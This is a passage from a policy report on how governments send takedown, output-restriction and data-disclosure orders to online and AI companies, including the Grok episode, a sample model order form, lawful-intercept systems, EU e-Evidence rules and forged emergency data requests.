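A duty to confirm requests in writing would slow some useful conversations. Officials should be able to warn a developer about a vulnerability without paperwork, so the duty should cover requests but not warnings. An official could still pressure a developer without making a request, by describing a danger and mentioning the previous company that ignored one. Sensitive intelligence is also easier to leak once it is written down, though a confirmation could refer to a classified annex. And a developer that expects trouble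 may restrict its model before anyone contacts it, leaving no request to record.

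## Writing orders that restrict outputs

European authorities already send urgent orders to online companies on a standard form. The European Union's Terrorist Content Online Regulation (2021/784), in use since June 2022, lets an authority in any member state order a hosting service to take down terrorist material within one hour. The regulation covers services that store what users upload and show it to the public, such as social networks and video sites. Much of the form would also work for an output restriction on an AI model, except the field identifying the content, because a model's future outputs have no web address.

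### How a European removal order works

An authority that has never sent a particular company an order must explain the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours before sending the first one, except in a justified emergency. This notice doesn't have to identify the content, so it reveals little, and it gives the company's staff time to find out who the sender is.

The order itself must contain:

- the issuing authority's details and its authentication of the order;
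- the reasons why the material is terrorist content, with a tick against one or more of five legal categories;
- the exact web address, and anything else needed to find the item;
- the regulation as the legal basis;
- the date, time and electronic signature;
- where the company and the user can challenge the order, and by when;
- if secrecy is necessary, an instruction not to tell the user, which lasts up to six weeks and can be extended once by another six.

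Every hosting company must publish a contact point that accepts electronic orders, along with the languages it works in. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a legal representative inside it. The authority must use a channel that leaves a written record and establishes who sent the order and exactly when it was sent and received. The Commission publishes a register of authorities so that companies can check a sender. Most member states send their orders through PERCI, a platform run by Europol, the EU's police agency.

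The company has one hour from receiving the order to delete the item or block it throughout the EU. It must also preserve a copy for six months and return a second form giving the time of removal. A company that persistently misses the deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

The company can use a third form to report that it cannot comply for reasons outside its control (including technical ones), that the order contains manifest errors, or that the order lacks necessary information. The hour then starts only when the obstacle is gone or the authority has sent the clarification. This is a good rule because the recipient of an unclear order can ask what it means without risking a fine. Anthropic had no such option in June, when it received a vague letter backed by criminal penalties.

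The form has no box for a company that thinks the material isn't terrorist content. The company has to remove the material first and object afterwards, in court or through a review by the authority in its home state. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights based on 62 interviews, recommends letting companies with a justified doubt challenge an order before complying.

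That would be dangerous for live footage of an attack, which can spread widely within the hour. But many orders seem less urgent. German federal police usually send a voluntary request first and issue a one-hour order only if the content is still up after two working days. Some officials told FRA that a response within 24 hours is acceptable. When police have already waited two days, they could probably wait a few more hours for a second opinion.

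### How many orders, and how many objections

EU member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders for terrorist content between July 2023 and October 2026, according to a European Commission evaluation reported in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). They also sent almost 190,000 referrals, which are requests that a company may refuse. The evaluation, which InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026) dates to November 26, came nearly two and a half years after the deadline set in the EU's regulation on terrorist content online.

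Use of removal orders under the EU terrorist content regulation has grown since the end of 2023 but remains uneven. At that time, the European Commission (2024) knew of at least 349 orders from six states. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that enforces the rules, counts 245 German orders in 2025, about half as many as in 2024. Irish police issued one, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

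Hardly anyone contests these orders. FRA found no court challenge in any member state by the end of 2024. German police received objections to six of their 2025 orders and withdrew all six. Officials told FRA that challenges are rare because they act only against obvious terrorist content. Other interviewees said that some companies never properly tell users why a post was removed, and that some orders didn't explain how to appeal. Both explanations are plausible, and the six withdrawals suggest that at least a few orders are mistaken.

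Companies took content down after 92% of orders, as of April 2025, but this doesn't settle the matter, because they couldn't refuse an order just because they disagreed with it. In Germany, they also removed content after 93% of voluntary requests. Fewer than 2% of demands across the EU were formal orders, so the regulation's list of what an order must contain applied to only a small part of what authorities asked for.

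### The minimum in the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets a lower standard for orders against any kind of illegal content. Article 9 doesn't give anyone the power to issue an order. That power comes from other EU or national laws, which "differ considerably", as a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services* puts it. Article 9 instead requires each order to include:

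- its legal basis;
- the reasons why the content is illegal, citing the specific provision;
- the identity of the issuing authority;
- enough information to locate the content, such as an exact web address;
- the ways in which the company and the user can seek redress;
- where relevant, the authority to which the company should report back.

The order must also cover no more territory than its purpose strictly requires. The authority must send it to the company's electronic contact point, either in a language the company has declared or with a translation of the main parts. There is no fixed deadline for removal. The company must report without undue delay whether and when it acted, and must tell the affected user.

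The Act now applies to at least part of ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But Article 9 covers orders against "specific items of illegal content", a phrase that poorly describes everything a chatbot might write in the future.

### India's formal route and its faster one

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government order a company to block content on grounds that include national security and public order. Under rules from 2009, a committee of officials normally examines each blocking request, and the company gets at least 48 hours to respond. In an emergency, the top civil servant in the IT ministry can order the block immediately, with written reasons but no hearing. The request must then go before the committee within 48 hours, and if the block isn't approved,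 the ministry must lift it. Disobeying an order is punishable by up to seven years in prison.

This emergency procedure is fairly well designed because it requires a second review within two days. Its main weaknesses are that all the reviewers work for the government and that the rules keep requests and orders confidential.

Most of the recent controversy concerns another route, the home ministry's Sahyog portal. Launched in 2024, it lets officials send removal notices under section 79 of the same Act. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but a platform that leaves unlawful content up after a notice loses that protection, as Digital Policy Alert's *Karnataka High Court dismissed X Corp’s writ petition* explains. The notice falls between an emergency order and an informal request, because the company may leave the post up but may then be liable for it as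 if it were its own.

X, formerly Twitter, asked the High Court of Karnataka to strike the system down, arguing that officials were using section 79 to avoid the safeguards of section 69A. Business Standard's *X to challenge Karnataka HC order upholding Sahyog portal validity* quotes the company's objection that officers could demand removal "based solely on allegations of 'illegality'", without a judge's involvement, and that platforms that refused faced criminal liability. Sharma (2025), in *X to challenge K'taka HC ruling on Sahyog Portal*, quotes its complaint that the portal was open to "millions of police officers".

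The government argues that immunity is a conditional privilege, and that the procedure can be lighter than under section 69A because nobody goes to prison merely for ignoring a section 79 notice. It also argues that online fraud and abuse spread quickly, and that a shared portal gets notices to the right people at each company.

On September 24, 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna ruled for the government. Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey explain in *Due Diligence over Due Process?* that the court considered the rule behind the notices a valid duty of care for platforms. The judge also held that X could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, because only Indian citizens have it. That seems an unsatisfying answer to the main problem, since many of the people whose posts are taken down are Indian citizens. A columnist in The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding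 Sahyog portal* criticizes the judgment for "paying lip service" to the limits on restricting speech.

X appealed to a larger bench of the court, which asked the government to respond, The South First reported in 2026. The judge had suggested that X meant to defy Indian law. To rebut this, X disclosed that it had received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641 (91%), according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*.

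The government has since changed the rules twice. From November 15, 2025, only senior officials could send these notices, generally joint secretaries in the ministries and specially authorised deputy inspectors general in the police. Each notice had to include its legal basis, the unlawful act and the exact web address, and a more senior official had to review the notices every month. This addressed much of X's complaint about the number of officers, but not its complaint about judges. From February 20, 2026, the government cut the time for complying from 36 hours to three, and from 24 hours to two for complaints about intimate images.

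Although India's three-hour deadline is longer than the EU's one hour, X's figure works out to about 160 requests a day, or 20 in every three-hour window, on any subject Indian law covers. EU removal orders led X to take down three accounts and 12 posts in all of 2025, according to X's *TERREG Report 2025*. A very short deadline is reasonable when orders are rare, cover one narrow subject and arrive on a form that staff recognise. Staff who receive thousands of notices a month and have three hours for each will mostly just comply.

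### Why a model is harder to restrict than a post

An order requiring a developer to restrict a model's outputs has to describe outputs that nobody has produced yet, in words that will apply to requests nobody has thought of. A removal order, by contrast, identifies an existing item, such as a video at a specific address. The official and the company can both view it, and the company complies by taking it down.

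The EU regulation couldn't be used for this. It applies to material that a service stores at a user's request and shows to a potentially unlimited audience, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's private answer to one person. If the user posts the answer on a social network, an authority can order the network to remove the post, but the model can still write the same thing for someone else.

Article 5 is the closest the regulation comes to controlling future content. An authority can find a company "exposed" to terrorist content, for instance after two final removal orders in a year, and require it to protect its service better. The company chooses how, and the authority can't make it use automated tools or monitor everything its users post. In Germany, companies removed 10,562 items under such measures in 2025. They received only 42 complaints but reinstated the content in seven of those cases.

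A model's developer has little choice but to automate the screening of answers, because nobody can read millions of them before users do. But when forbidden requests are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can wrongly block many permitted answers.

Suppose an image service receives ten million requests a day, and 10,000 of them are for forbidden content. A classifier that catches 99% of these lets 100 through. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, it refuses 99,900 of them, about ten for every forbidden one it stops. A stricter setting might halve the misses to 50 but raise wrongful blocks to 3%. The developer would then refuse almost 200,000 more harmless requests a day to stop 50 more forbidden ones. That may be worth it for instructions to build a biological weapon, but it is hard to justify for jokes insulting a minister.

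An order that restricts outputs needs to set an error rate the developer can meet and limit how many harmless requests the developer may block.

### What governments did about Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own post.

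Governments responded to Grok in several ways. On January 2, 2026, India's IT ministry told X to remove unlawful images, review Grok's safeguards and report back within 72 hours, and warned that X could lose its protection from liability. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok on January 10 and 11. On January 16, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a demand backed by the threat of a lawsuit. The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok and opened a formal investigation on January 26.

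Ordinary removal orders could take down posted images one address at a time, but Grok was making new ones much faster than officials could list them. Stopping the new images required restricting the model.

The obvious description of the harm is "sexualised images of real people without their consent", but a classifier can't detect consent from a photograph and a written request. The same request might come from a stranger or from the woman in the picture. The classifier often can't determine whether a face belongs to a real person, or whether that person is 17 or 19. The rule therefore has to use something the classifier can detect instead.

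X did this in mid-January, when it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. That rule stops an adult from editing her own holiday photo this way, and it still allows a humiliating picture of a clothed person. Any substitute based on what is visible in an image will make both kinds of error, so an official drafting an order should decide which kind matters more instead of leaving the developer to guess.

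A restriction's effect also depends on which products it covers. Reuters journalists tested Grok after the change, using photographs of themselves and colleagues, and got sexualised images from 45 of 55 prompts in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. Grok's public account seemed to refuse such requests, but the chatbot still accepted many of them when used privately. An order that mentioned only the public account would not have covered the chatbot.

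Indonesia and Malaysia avoided having to describe the prohibited outputs by blocking the whole service. Officials can easily check that a block is in place, but these blocks also cut off every harmless use, and anyone with software that disguises their location could get around them. Malaysia restored access on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, after X had promised safeguards. A total block is defensible for a few days if the developer can't show that anything narrower works, but it would be much harder to defend as a permanent response to the misuse of one feature.

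### A model order form

The form below adapts the European form to an AI model. It is filled in for an invented case, similar to Grok's, in which Larkspur AI's image editor, Kestrel, alters photographs to make people appear undressed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Issuing authority | Office for Online Safety; name and post of the official; reference number OS-114 |
| 2. Approval | Name of the second official or judge who approved the order, and the time |
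| 3. Legal power | Section of the Act, and the words that allow an output restriction |
| 4. Recipient | Larkspur's registered contact point; time sent |
| 5. Products covered | Kestrel in the app, on the website and through the API, including resellers |
| 6. Outputs to block | Edits that make a clothed person in an uploaded photograph appear nude, or in underwear, swimwear or see-through clothing |
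| 7. Outputs to leave alone | Edits that don't change clothing; drawings of invented people; clothing shops whose accounts Larkspur has verified |
| 8. Evidence | "On May 4 our testers obtained such images in 31 of 40 attempts." Prompts attached |
| 9. First step | Within three hours, switch off editing of photographs that show people |
| 10. Lasting step | Any method Larkspur chooses. It may restore editing when it passes the test in field 11 |
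| 11. Test | No forbidden image in 300 attempts by our testers, and no more than 10 refusals in 500 harmless edits |
| 12. Territory | Users in this country |
| 13. Images already published | Web addresses, on a separate removal order to each host |
| 14. Records | Preserve Kestrel's safety settings and test results for 60 days |
| 15. Telling users | Larkspur may publish this order, without the attached prompts |
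| 16. Expiry | Noon on May 19, unless renewed in writing with new test results |
| 17. Challenge | Name of the court, the deadline, and a telephone number for questions |

The European Commission's *Template for detection orders*, drafted for a 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse material, is a precedent for Field 2. It has separate spaces for the authority that requested the order and the judicial or independent authority that issued it. This separation is useful even when both officials work in the same building, because the issuing official has to read the other's request.

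Fields 6 and 7 are the hardest to write. Field 6 avoids the question of consent by comparing the uploaded photograph with the result, which a classifier can do. Including swimwear covers much of what happened with Grok, but it would also stop clothing shops from showing their stock on a photographed model, so field 7 makes an exception for that use. The official should attach examples of both prohibited and permitted outputs, especially borderline ones, because engineers can build a classifier more easily from fifty good examples than from a paragraph of legal prose.

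The figure of 300 attempts in field 11 is based on the same arithmetic as the pump-controller test. If Kestrel still failed 1% of the time, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing. A pass is evidence only about requests like those in the test, and people who want these images will look for new wordings, so the testers should keep some prompts secret and add new ones as they find them. The limit on refusals is also needed because Larkspur could otherwise pass by refusing nearly everything.

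Testing is harder where children are concerned, because in many countries it is a crime to create a sexualised image of a child, even to check whether a filter works. The testers would have to use photographs of consenting adults and separately check that Kestrel refuses to edit the clothing of anyone who might be under 18. They could do the second check with ordinary requests, such as changing a school uniform into a raincoat.

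Field 12 limits the order to one country, as the Digital Services Act would require unless the order's purpose needed a wider scope. Larkspur might still apply the change everywhere because that is simpler than maintaining two versions, but the official shouldn't demand this without a legal power that applies abroad.

The reply form needs more boxes than the European one. Besides impossibility, errors and missing information, Larkspur should be able to report that it can't tell two kinds of output apart, or that a narrower first step would work equally well. For example, it might be able to switch off only edits to clothing within the three hours. Ticking a box should pause the deadline only for the affected part of the order, or a reluctant developer could delay compliance by claiming that every sentence is unclear. The authority needs someone on duty who understands the model well enough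 to answer.

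## Building a channel for handing over data

A developer can't take back conversations once it has given them to the government. Telecom carriers have dealt with this problem for decades in *lawful intercept*, the legal procedures and technical systems they use to give authorised agencies access to communications. Intruders have broken into those systems at least twice, so AI developers can learn from both the carriers' methods and their mistakes.

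### Who turns on a wiretap

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires American carriers to build networks that can isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to an agency. But the agency can't start the interception itself. Section 105 (*Systems security and integrity*) requires both a court order or other lawful authorisation and the "affirmative intervention" of an officer or employee of the carrier. The carrier should therefore refuse to help an official without this authorisation, and its employees should not start a wiretap that no agency has ordered.

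The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote the detailed rules. Its summary in *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999) adds that employees must know about an interception as well as intervene in it. The current rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control*, requires each carrier to appoint a senior officer or employee responsible for interceptions, and to give agencies a way to reach that person or another contact at any hour. The carrier must also tell the affected agencies, within a reasonable time, if an interception has been exposed to unauthorised people or unlawful surveillance has taken place on its premises.

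A companion rule requires the carrier to keep a signed certificate for every interception, authorised or not. The certificate must give the line involved, the start time, the type of interception, the officer who presented the authorisation, the person who signed that authorisation, and the employee who oversaw the work. The carrier decides how long it is reasonable to keep the certificate.

These rules divide power well but have two gaps. They require a carrier to report a compromise to the agencies but not to the customers whose calls were exposed, and they set no fixed deadline for the report. The certificate also depends on somebody at the carrier knowing about the interception.

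CALEA almost certainly doesn't cover AI developers. Its definitions, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, cover common carriers, commercial mobile services, and services that have replaced a substantial part of the local telephone exchange. A legislator could still copy its rule that an employee must act before any data leaves the company.

### Sending a warrant electronically

European carriers and agencies can exchange warrants in a standard electronic format. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute updated it in May 2026 as ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Interface for warrant information* (2026), also known as TS 103 120. A typical order goes through these steps:

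1. The agency sends a copy of the warrant, with details of who approved it.
2. It creates an authorisation record giving the legal basis, the period of validity and the carrier that must act. A flag can mark an order issued under emergency procedures, for example orally.
3. It adds a task describing what the carrier should do.
4. The carrier's system checks the message's format and address, and replies. A successful reply means only that the system could read the request.
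5. The carrier's system records the order's status, such as approved, rejected, expired or invalid. The agency can enter the status it wants but can't set the actual one.
6. The carrier delivers the data. Intercepted calls travel over separate connections, while the carrier can send stored records through this one or leave them for the agency to collect.

The fifth step is the electronic equivalent of section 105, because the agency makes a request that the recipient's system can accept or reject. A country that wants a court or ministry to stand between the agency and the carrier can link several of these two-party exchanges.

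The format would need few changes for an AI developer. ETSI notes that it can also carry preservation orders and requests for stored data, so an agency could name a chatbot account instead of a phone number. But the standard leaves each country to decide who may approve a warrant, and a correctly formatted message can still contain an unlawful order. A checksum on the attached warrant shows only that the file arrived intact, so the sender also needs a digital signature to show who wrote it.

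### The Greek wiretaps

In March 2005, engineers discovered that intruders had planted software in Vodafone Greece's network. Since around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics, it had been copying the calls of about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several ministers.

In a 2007 reconstruction of the case in IEEE Spectrum, computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis explain that the network's Ericsson switches came with interception functions built in. Vodafone hadn't bought the separate software that lets a carrier's staff order wiretaps and see which ones are running. So when the intruders used the built-in functions, Vodafone's staff had no screen that would have shown the wiretaps.

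Vodafone found out by accident, when Ericsson investigated why customers' text messages had failed to arrive. Vodafone then removed the software quickly, which probably warned the intruders, and later lost logs that might have helped identify them. The public didn't hear about the case until February 2006.

A legal duty to involve an employee would not have stopped the Greek wiretaps, because the equipment worked without an employee's help. An AI developer should therefore avoid installing tools for extracting user data unless it uses them. A good log of approved orders would not have revealed the wiretaps either, since nobody had approved them. The developer should also regularly compare the data that has left its systems with the orders on file, using a record that the extraction tool can't alter.

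### Salt Typhoon and the FCC's reversal

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, broke into several American telecom carriers. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers might have reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. A month later the FBI and CISA confirmed part of this, saying the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

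The statement shows that the hackers obtained material connected with surveillance orders, but not that they used the carriers' wiretap equipment to listen to anyone. A foreign intelligence service can use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI has discovered, even without hearing the calls. A developer would face the same problem if it kept every government demand in one searchable system, because a thief could learn who was under investigation without opening any conversations.

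In January 2025 the FCC responded with a ruling that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025), the ruling suggested that a carrier could break the law by failing to adopt certain security practices. The commission, by then under new leadership, withdrew the ruling on November 20 and dropped a proposal for new cybersecurity requirements. In its published notice (2025), the FCC said that the ruling misread the Act and that the proposed requirements would have been ineffective. In a press release (2025), it added that carriers had strengthened their security after months of talks with the agency.

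Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, objected that the hack had shown "just how few incentives exist" to make companies fix such weaknesses. The majority has a reasonable legal point, because section 105 is about who can activate an interception, and the January ruling stretched it to cover a carrier's whole network. But on the narrower reading, a carrier that lets hackers copy its list of targets may not have broken section 105 if nobody started a wiretap. A law that makes companies build a channel for the government should clearly require them to secure it, so that nobody has to infer that duty after a break-in.

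### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation (2023/1543) has applied since August 18, 2026, in every member state except Denmark. It lets an authority in one country send an order directly to a service provider in another. A *production order* demands data, and a *preservation order* stops the provider from deleting it in the meantime. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) notes that where the provider stores the data is not decisive, and that fines can reach 2% of worldwide turnover. A&L Goodbody points out that the regulation covers only stored data, not live interception.

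The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, and eight hours in an emergency. The regulation requires more senior approval for more sensitive data. A prosecutor can approve an order for subscriber details, such as a name and address. For the content of communications, a judge, a court or an investigating judge must issue or validate the order. In an emergency, police may sometimes demand subscriber details before the order is validated, but they must get validation within 48 hours. Orders for content need a judge's approval beforehand, even in an emergency.

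The second check, by authorities in the provider's own country, is the weaker protection. When an order seeks content, those authorities normally receive a copy and have ten days to object. In an emergency they have 96 hours, but the provider must hand over the data within eight hours, so investigators could have the conversations for 88 hours before the deadline to object. If an objection succeeds, investigators must delete the data or restrict its use, but they may already have read it.

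The European Union's 2025 technical rules describe an exchange system in which each country runs its own system and shared access points called e-CODEX connect them. The exchange has no central database of orders, which makes it safer than one that does, although an intruder in one national system could still see that country's orders.

The regulation is only partly working so far. A week before the start date, ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out* reported that the exchange system was unfinished, though the rules allow authorities to use other means. Most member states had also not finished writing the companion directive into national law. The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026) reports that Portugal published its law on August 20, about six months after the directive's deadline, and gave providers another six months to appoint someone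 to receive orders.

Lawyers disagree about what these gaps mean for providers. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* argues that authorities can send orders even if the country where a provider has its representative hasn't finished its legislation. *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare?*, by Morgan, Guard and Rexin, says they cannot. It also reports that authorities in several countries, including Germany, Italy and Sweden, can now issue orders, and that some appear to have begun. A provider that prefers the second interpretation would still be unwise to ignore an eight-hour order, but it could preserve the data immediately and ask the sender to explain the legal position.

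It is also unclear how far the regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that store or process data for their users if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that keeps old conversations so that users can return to them arguably qualifies, although a developer could reply that people mainly use it to get answers. American law also restricts what US developers may disclose to foreign governments, and ComplexDiscovery notes that no EU-US agreement resolves the conflict.

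### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires American agencies to obtain a warrant or its equivalent before the company discloses the content of conversations. A subpoena is enough for details such as a user's name, email address or payment information. The agency must identify the account, the records it wants and the period they cover. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days on request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again.

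Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires a judicially authorised order under Irish law before it hands over data. Authorities outside Ireland must normally go through government-to-government channels. The e-Evidence Regulation is largely meant to remove that step, so OpenAI will have to revise this part of its policy if the regulation covers ChatGPT.

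Anthropic likewise requires valid legal process and says it may reject requests that are vague or too broad. If an agency wants data about a business customer, Anthropic generally asks it to approach the customer first. Both companies say they notify affected users, except when the law forbids it or in cases such as emergencies.

Both also make an exception for emergency data requests. OpenAI wants the agency to describe the emergency, say why there is no time for legal process, and explain how the data would help avert the harm. The company then decides whether to disclose, whereas under the European procedure a judge decides and the company must obey within hours. The American approach is faster when a judge is hard to reach, but it relies on the company's staff to recognise a bad request, and impostors have exploited that.

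The companies' counts of requests are still small. They come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* and Anthropic's previous report. The figures in brackets show how many requests led to disclosure, where available.

| Company and period | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
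| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Anthropic also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in late 2025. That was the latest period reported in its *Transparency Hub* (2026) as of the July 2026 update.

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. It doesn't explain the difference, but some of the emergency requests may have been incomplete, concerned accounts that didn't exist, or described something short of an emergency. An automatic system that accepted any request labeled an emergency would have disclosed much more.

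The table leaves out national security demands, which American law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 for 2024. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI received none or almost as many as all its other demands, which totaled 309.

### Demands for weights and technical documents

These policies and counts concern user data. The table would not include a government demand for a model's weights or for documents about how the developer built it, even though such a demand could matter far more than one for any single user's records.

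When an agency asks for a user's conversations, the person with the most to lose is usually absent, and the company may have little reason to fight the request. That is why the law requires a warrant and companies promise to notify users. A company has a stronger reason to resist a request for its model weights, because they are its most valuable property. But its interests aren't the same as the public's. A developer that wants a government contract might volunteer a copy of its weights, which could later leak.

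An official can also narrow a demand for user records, for example to one account and one week. Narrowing a demand for weights is much harder, because part of the file is of little use and anyone with the whole file can run the full model. The usual reason for an emergency request doesn't apply to weights either, since they won't reveal where a kidnapping victim is, the way the kidnapper's conversations might.

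If an agency needs to know what a model can do, its staff can test the model on the developer's servers, with some safeguards switched off if necessary. The developer then keeps the only copy of the model. This works only if the developer gives testers the same model it offers customers, which the agency could check by comparing the two models' answers.

Technical documents fall somewhere in between. The developer can remove irrelevant passages or let officials read the documents in its offices, but test results may show an attacker exactly where the safeguards are weak. Officials also rarely need these documents within hours. PR Times' *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a broad subpoena in June 2026 for documents on matters including advertising, data handling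 and effects on children. An ordinary subpoena like this gives the two sides' lawyers time to argue over its scope.

An emergency channel should carry only user records and preservation orders. The developer should keep its model weights on systems that the channel can't reach, so that neither a hurried employee nor an intruder could send them through it.

### A permanent connection or a person

The government could ask for a permanent connection that lets an agency retrieve a user's conversations as soon as it enters a valid order. This would work quickly at any hour, treat every request the same way, and check a digital signature more reliably than a tired employee can judge a letterhead. Supporters can fairly say that staff make mistakes and sometimes leak information, and that eight hours is little time to find a lawyer at the weekend.

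The main argument against an automatic connection is that a single break-in could expose far more data. Suppose a thief steals an agency's login to Larkspur AI, the invented developer, and nobody notices for a week. If the connection returns 1,000 accounts an hour, the thief can take 168,000. If Larkspur's staff must release each account by hand and can manage 20 a day, the thief gets at most 140, even if the staff never become suspicious. An automatic system could have a daily limit too, but officials would press the company to raise it whenever they had a large investigation.

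A phone call is gone once it ends, so an agency that wants to hear it must have the equipment ready beforehand. That gave carriers another reason to build in permanent access, but it mostly doesn't apply to AI developers. Chatbot developers usually store conversations for at least some weeks, so an agency can have them preserved within minutes and collect them after someone has checked the order.

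An American preservation request covers only data that already exists, so an agency following a suspect might have to send a new order every day. Some business customers also arrange for the developer to store nothing, which leaves no data to preserve. In the rare case where daily orders are too slow, a court could approve live monitoring of one account, which engineers would set up by hand and remove afterwards.

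Current volumes also don't justify an automatic connection. OpenAI's 794 requests in the first half of 2026 come to between four and five a day, with an emergency request about once a week. Anthropic's 29 requests in late 2025, including those for preservation, come to about one every six days. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five employees, which would be wasteful for Anthropic's volume. An on-call duty officer with a trained deputy could meet an eight-hour deadline.

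The better arrangement is a permanent, authenticated channel for orders with no automatic access to the data. OpenAI already has part of this, since agencies must submit requests through a portal called Kodex. For Larkspur, a full version would work like this:

- The agency submits a signed order through the portal, which has no connection to stored conversations.
- An employee preserves the data at once, which does little harm if the order turns out to be false.
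- After the checks, that employee copies only the records in the order, and a second employee approves their release.
- Larkspur encrypts the file so that only the agency named in the order can open it.
- Once a case closes, Larkspur moves the order out of the portal, so that a break-in doesn't reveal years of investigations.

Requiring two employees to approve an urgent disclosure delays it by perhaps 15 minutes if both are on call. That delay could matter in a kidnapping, so Larkspur might let one person release the suspect's most recent login location while the second reviews the request for conversations.

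The pressure to automate will grow with the number of requests. OpenAI's total rose about two and a half times between late 2025 and early 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, the company would receive around 5,000 requests in the first half of 2027, or nearly 30 a day. Software could then do most of the work by rejecting unsigned orders, finding the right account and preparing the file. A person should still approve each release, so that someone can notice if an agency suddenly asks for fifty journalists' accounts.

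## How forged orders get obeyed

Companies have repeatedly given customers' data to people pretending to be police. Criminals have been sending false emergency data requests since at least 2021, and others have used fake court orders to get web pages removed from search results. No false order to suspend an AI model is publicly known, so any estimate of that risk has to be based on these older frauds.

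### Fake requests for user data

In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers in mid-2021. South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials* cites three people with knowledge of the matter. It describes a months-long campaign against many technology companies by hackers, some of whom researchers suspected were minors. Engadget's *Apple, Facebook and Discord reportedly gave user data to hackers* adds that Discord disclosed the IP address history of accounts tied to one phone number. The forged requests reportedly came from real email accounts that the hackers had broken into.

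Forged requests can yield a person's address and phone number. A later Bloomberg report, summarised by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, found that criminals had used data from such requests to break into accounts and to extort women and minors, sometimes for sexual images.

According to the US Justice Department's *Two Men Charged for Breaching Federal Law Enforcement Database*, Nicholas Ceraolo got into a Bangladeshi police official's email account in early 2022. He posed as an officer, told a social media platform that one of its subscribers had taken part in "child extortion", and received the subscriber's address, email address and phone number. Employees of a gaming platform recognised a similar request as fraudulent and discussed it publicly. An associate then sent a forged subpoena to one of that platform's vendors, which provided no information.

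Ceraolo and an accomplice, Sagar Steven Singh, also used a police officer's stolen password to enter a federal portal. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that the portal belonged to the Drug Enforcement Administration and searched 16 databases. The Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft* reports that Ceraolo was sentenced to 25 months in prison in May 2025 and Singh to 27 months a few days later.

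By 2024 there was a market in official email accounts. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests*, a notice to companies dated November 4, 2024, describes a seller who claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Another seller offered real stolen subpoenas for use in forged requests. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, but the notice also includes a request that PayPal confirmed receiving. PayPal refused the request, which cited a child-trafficking investigation and gave a case number.

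Since then, three more cases have become public:

- In September 2025 a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed on Telegram to have access to the portal through which police request data from Google. As Paganini (2025), in *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*, reports, Google confirmed that someone had created a fake account there and shut it down. No user data was lost, according to TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal*.
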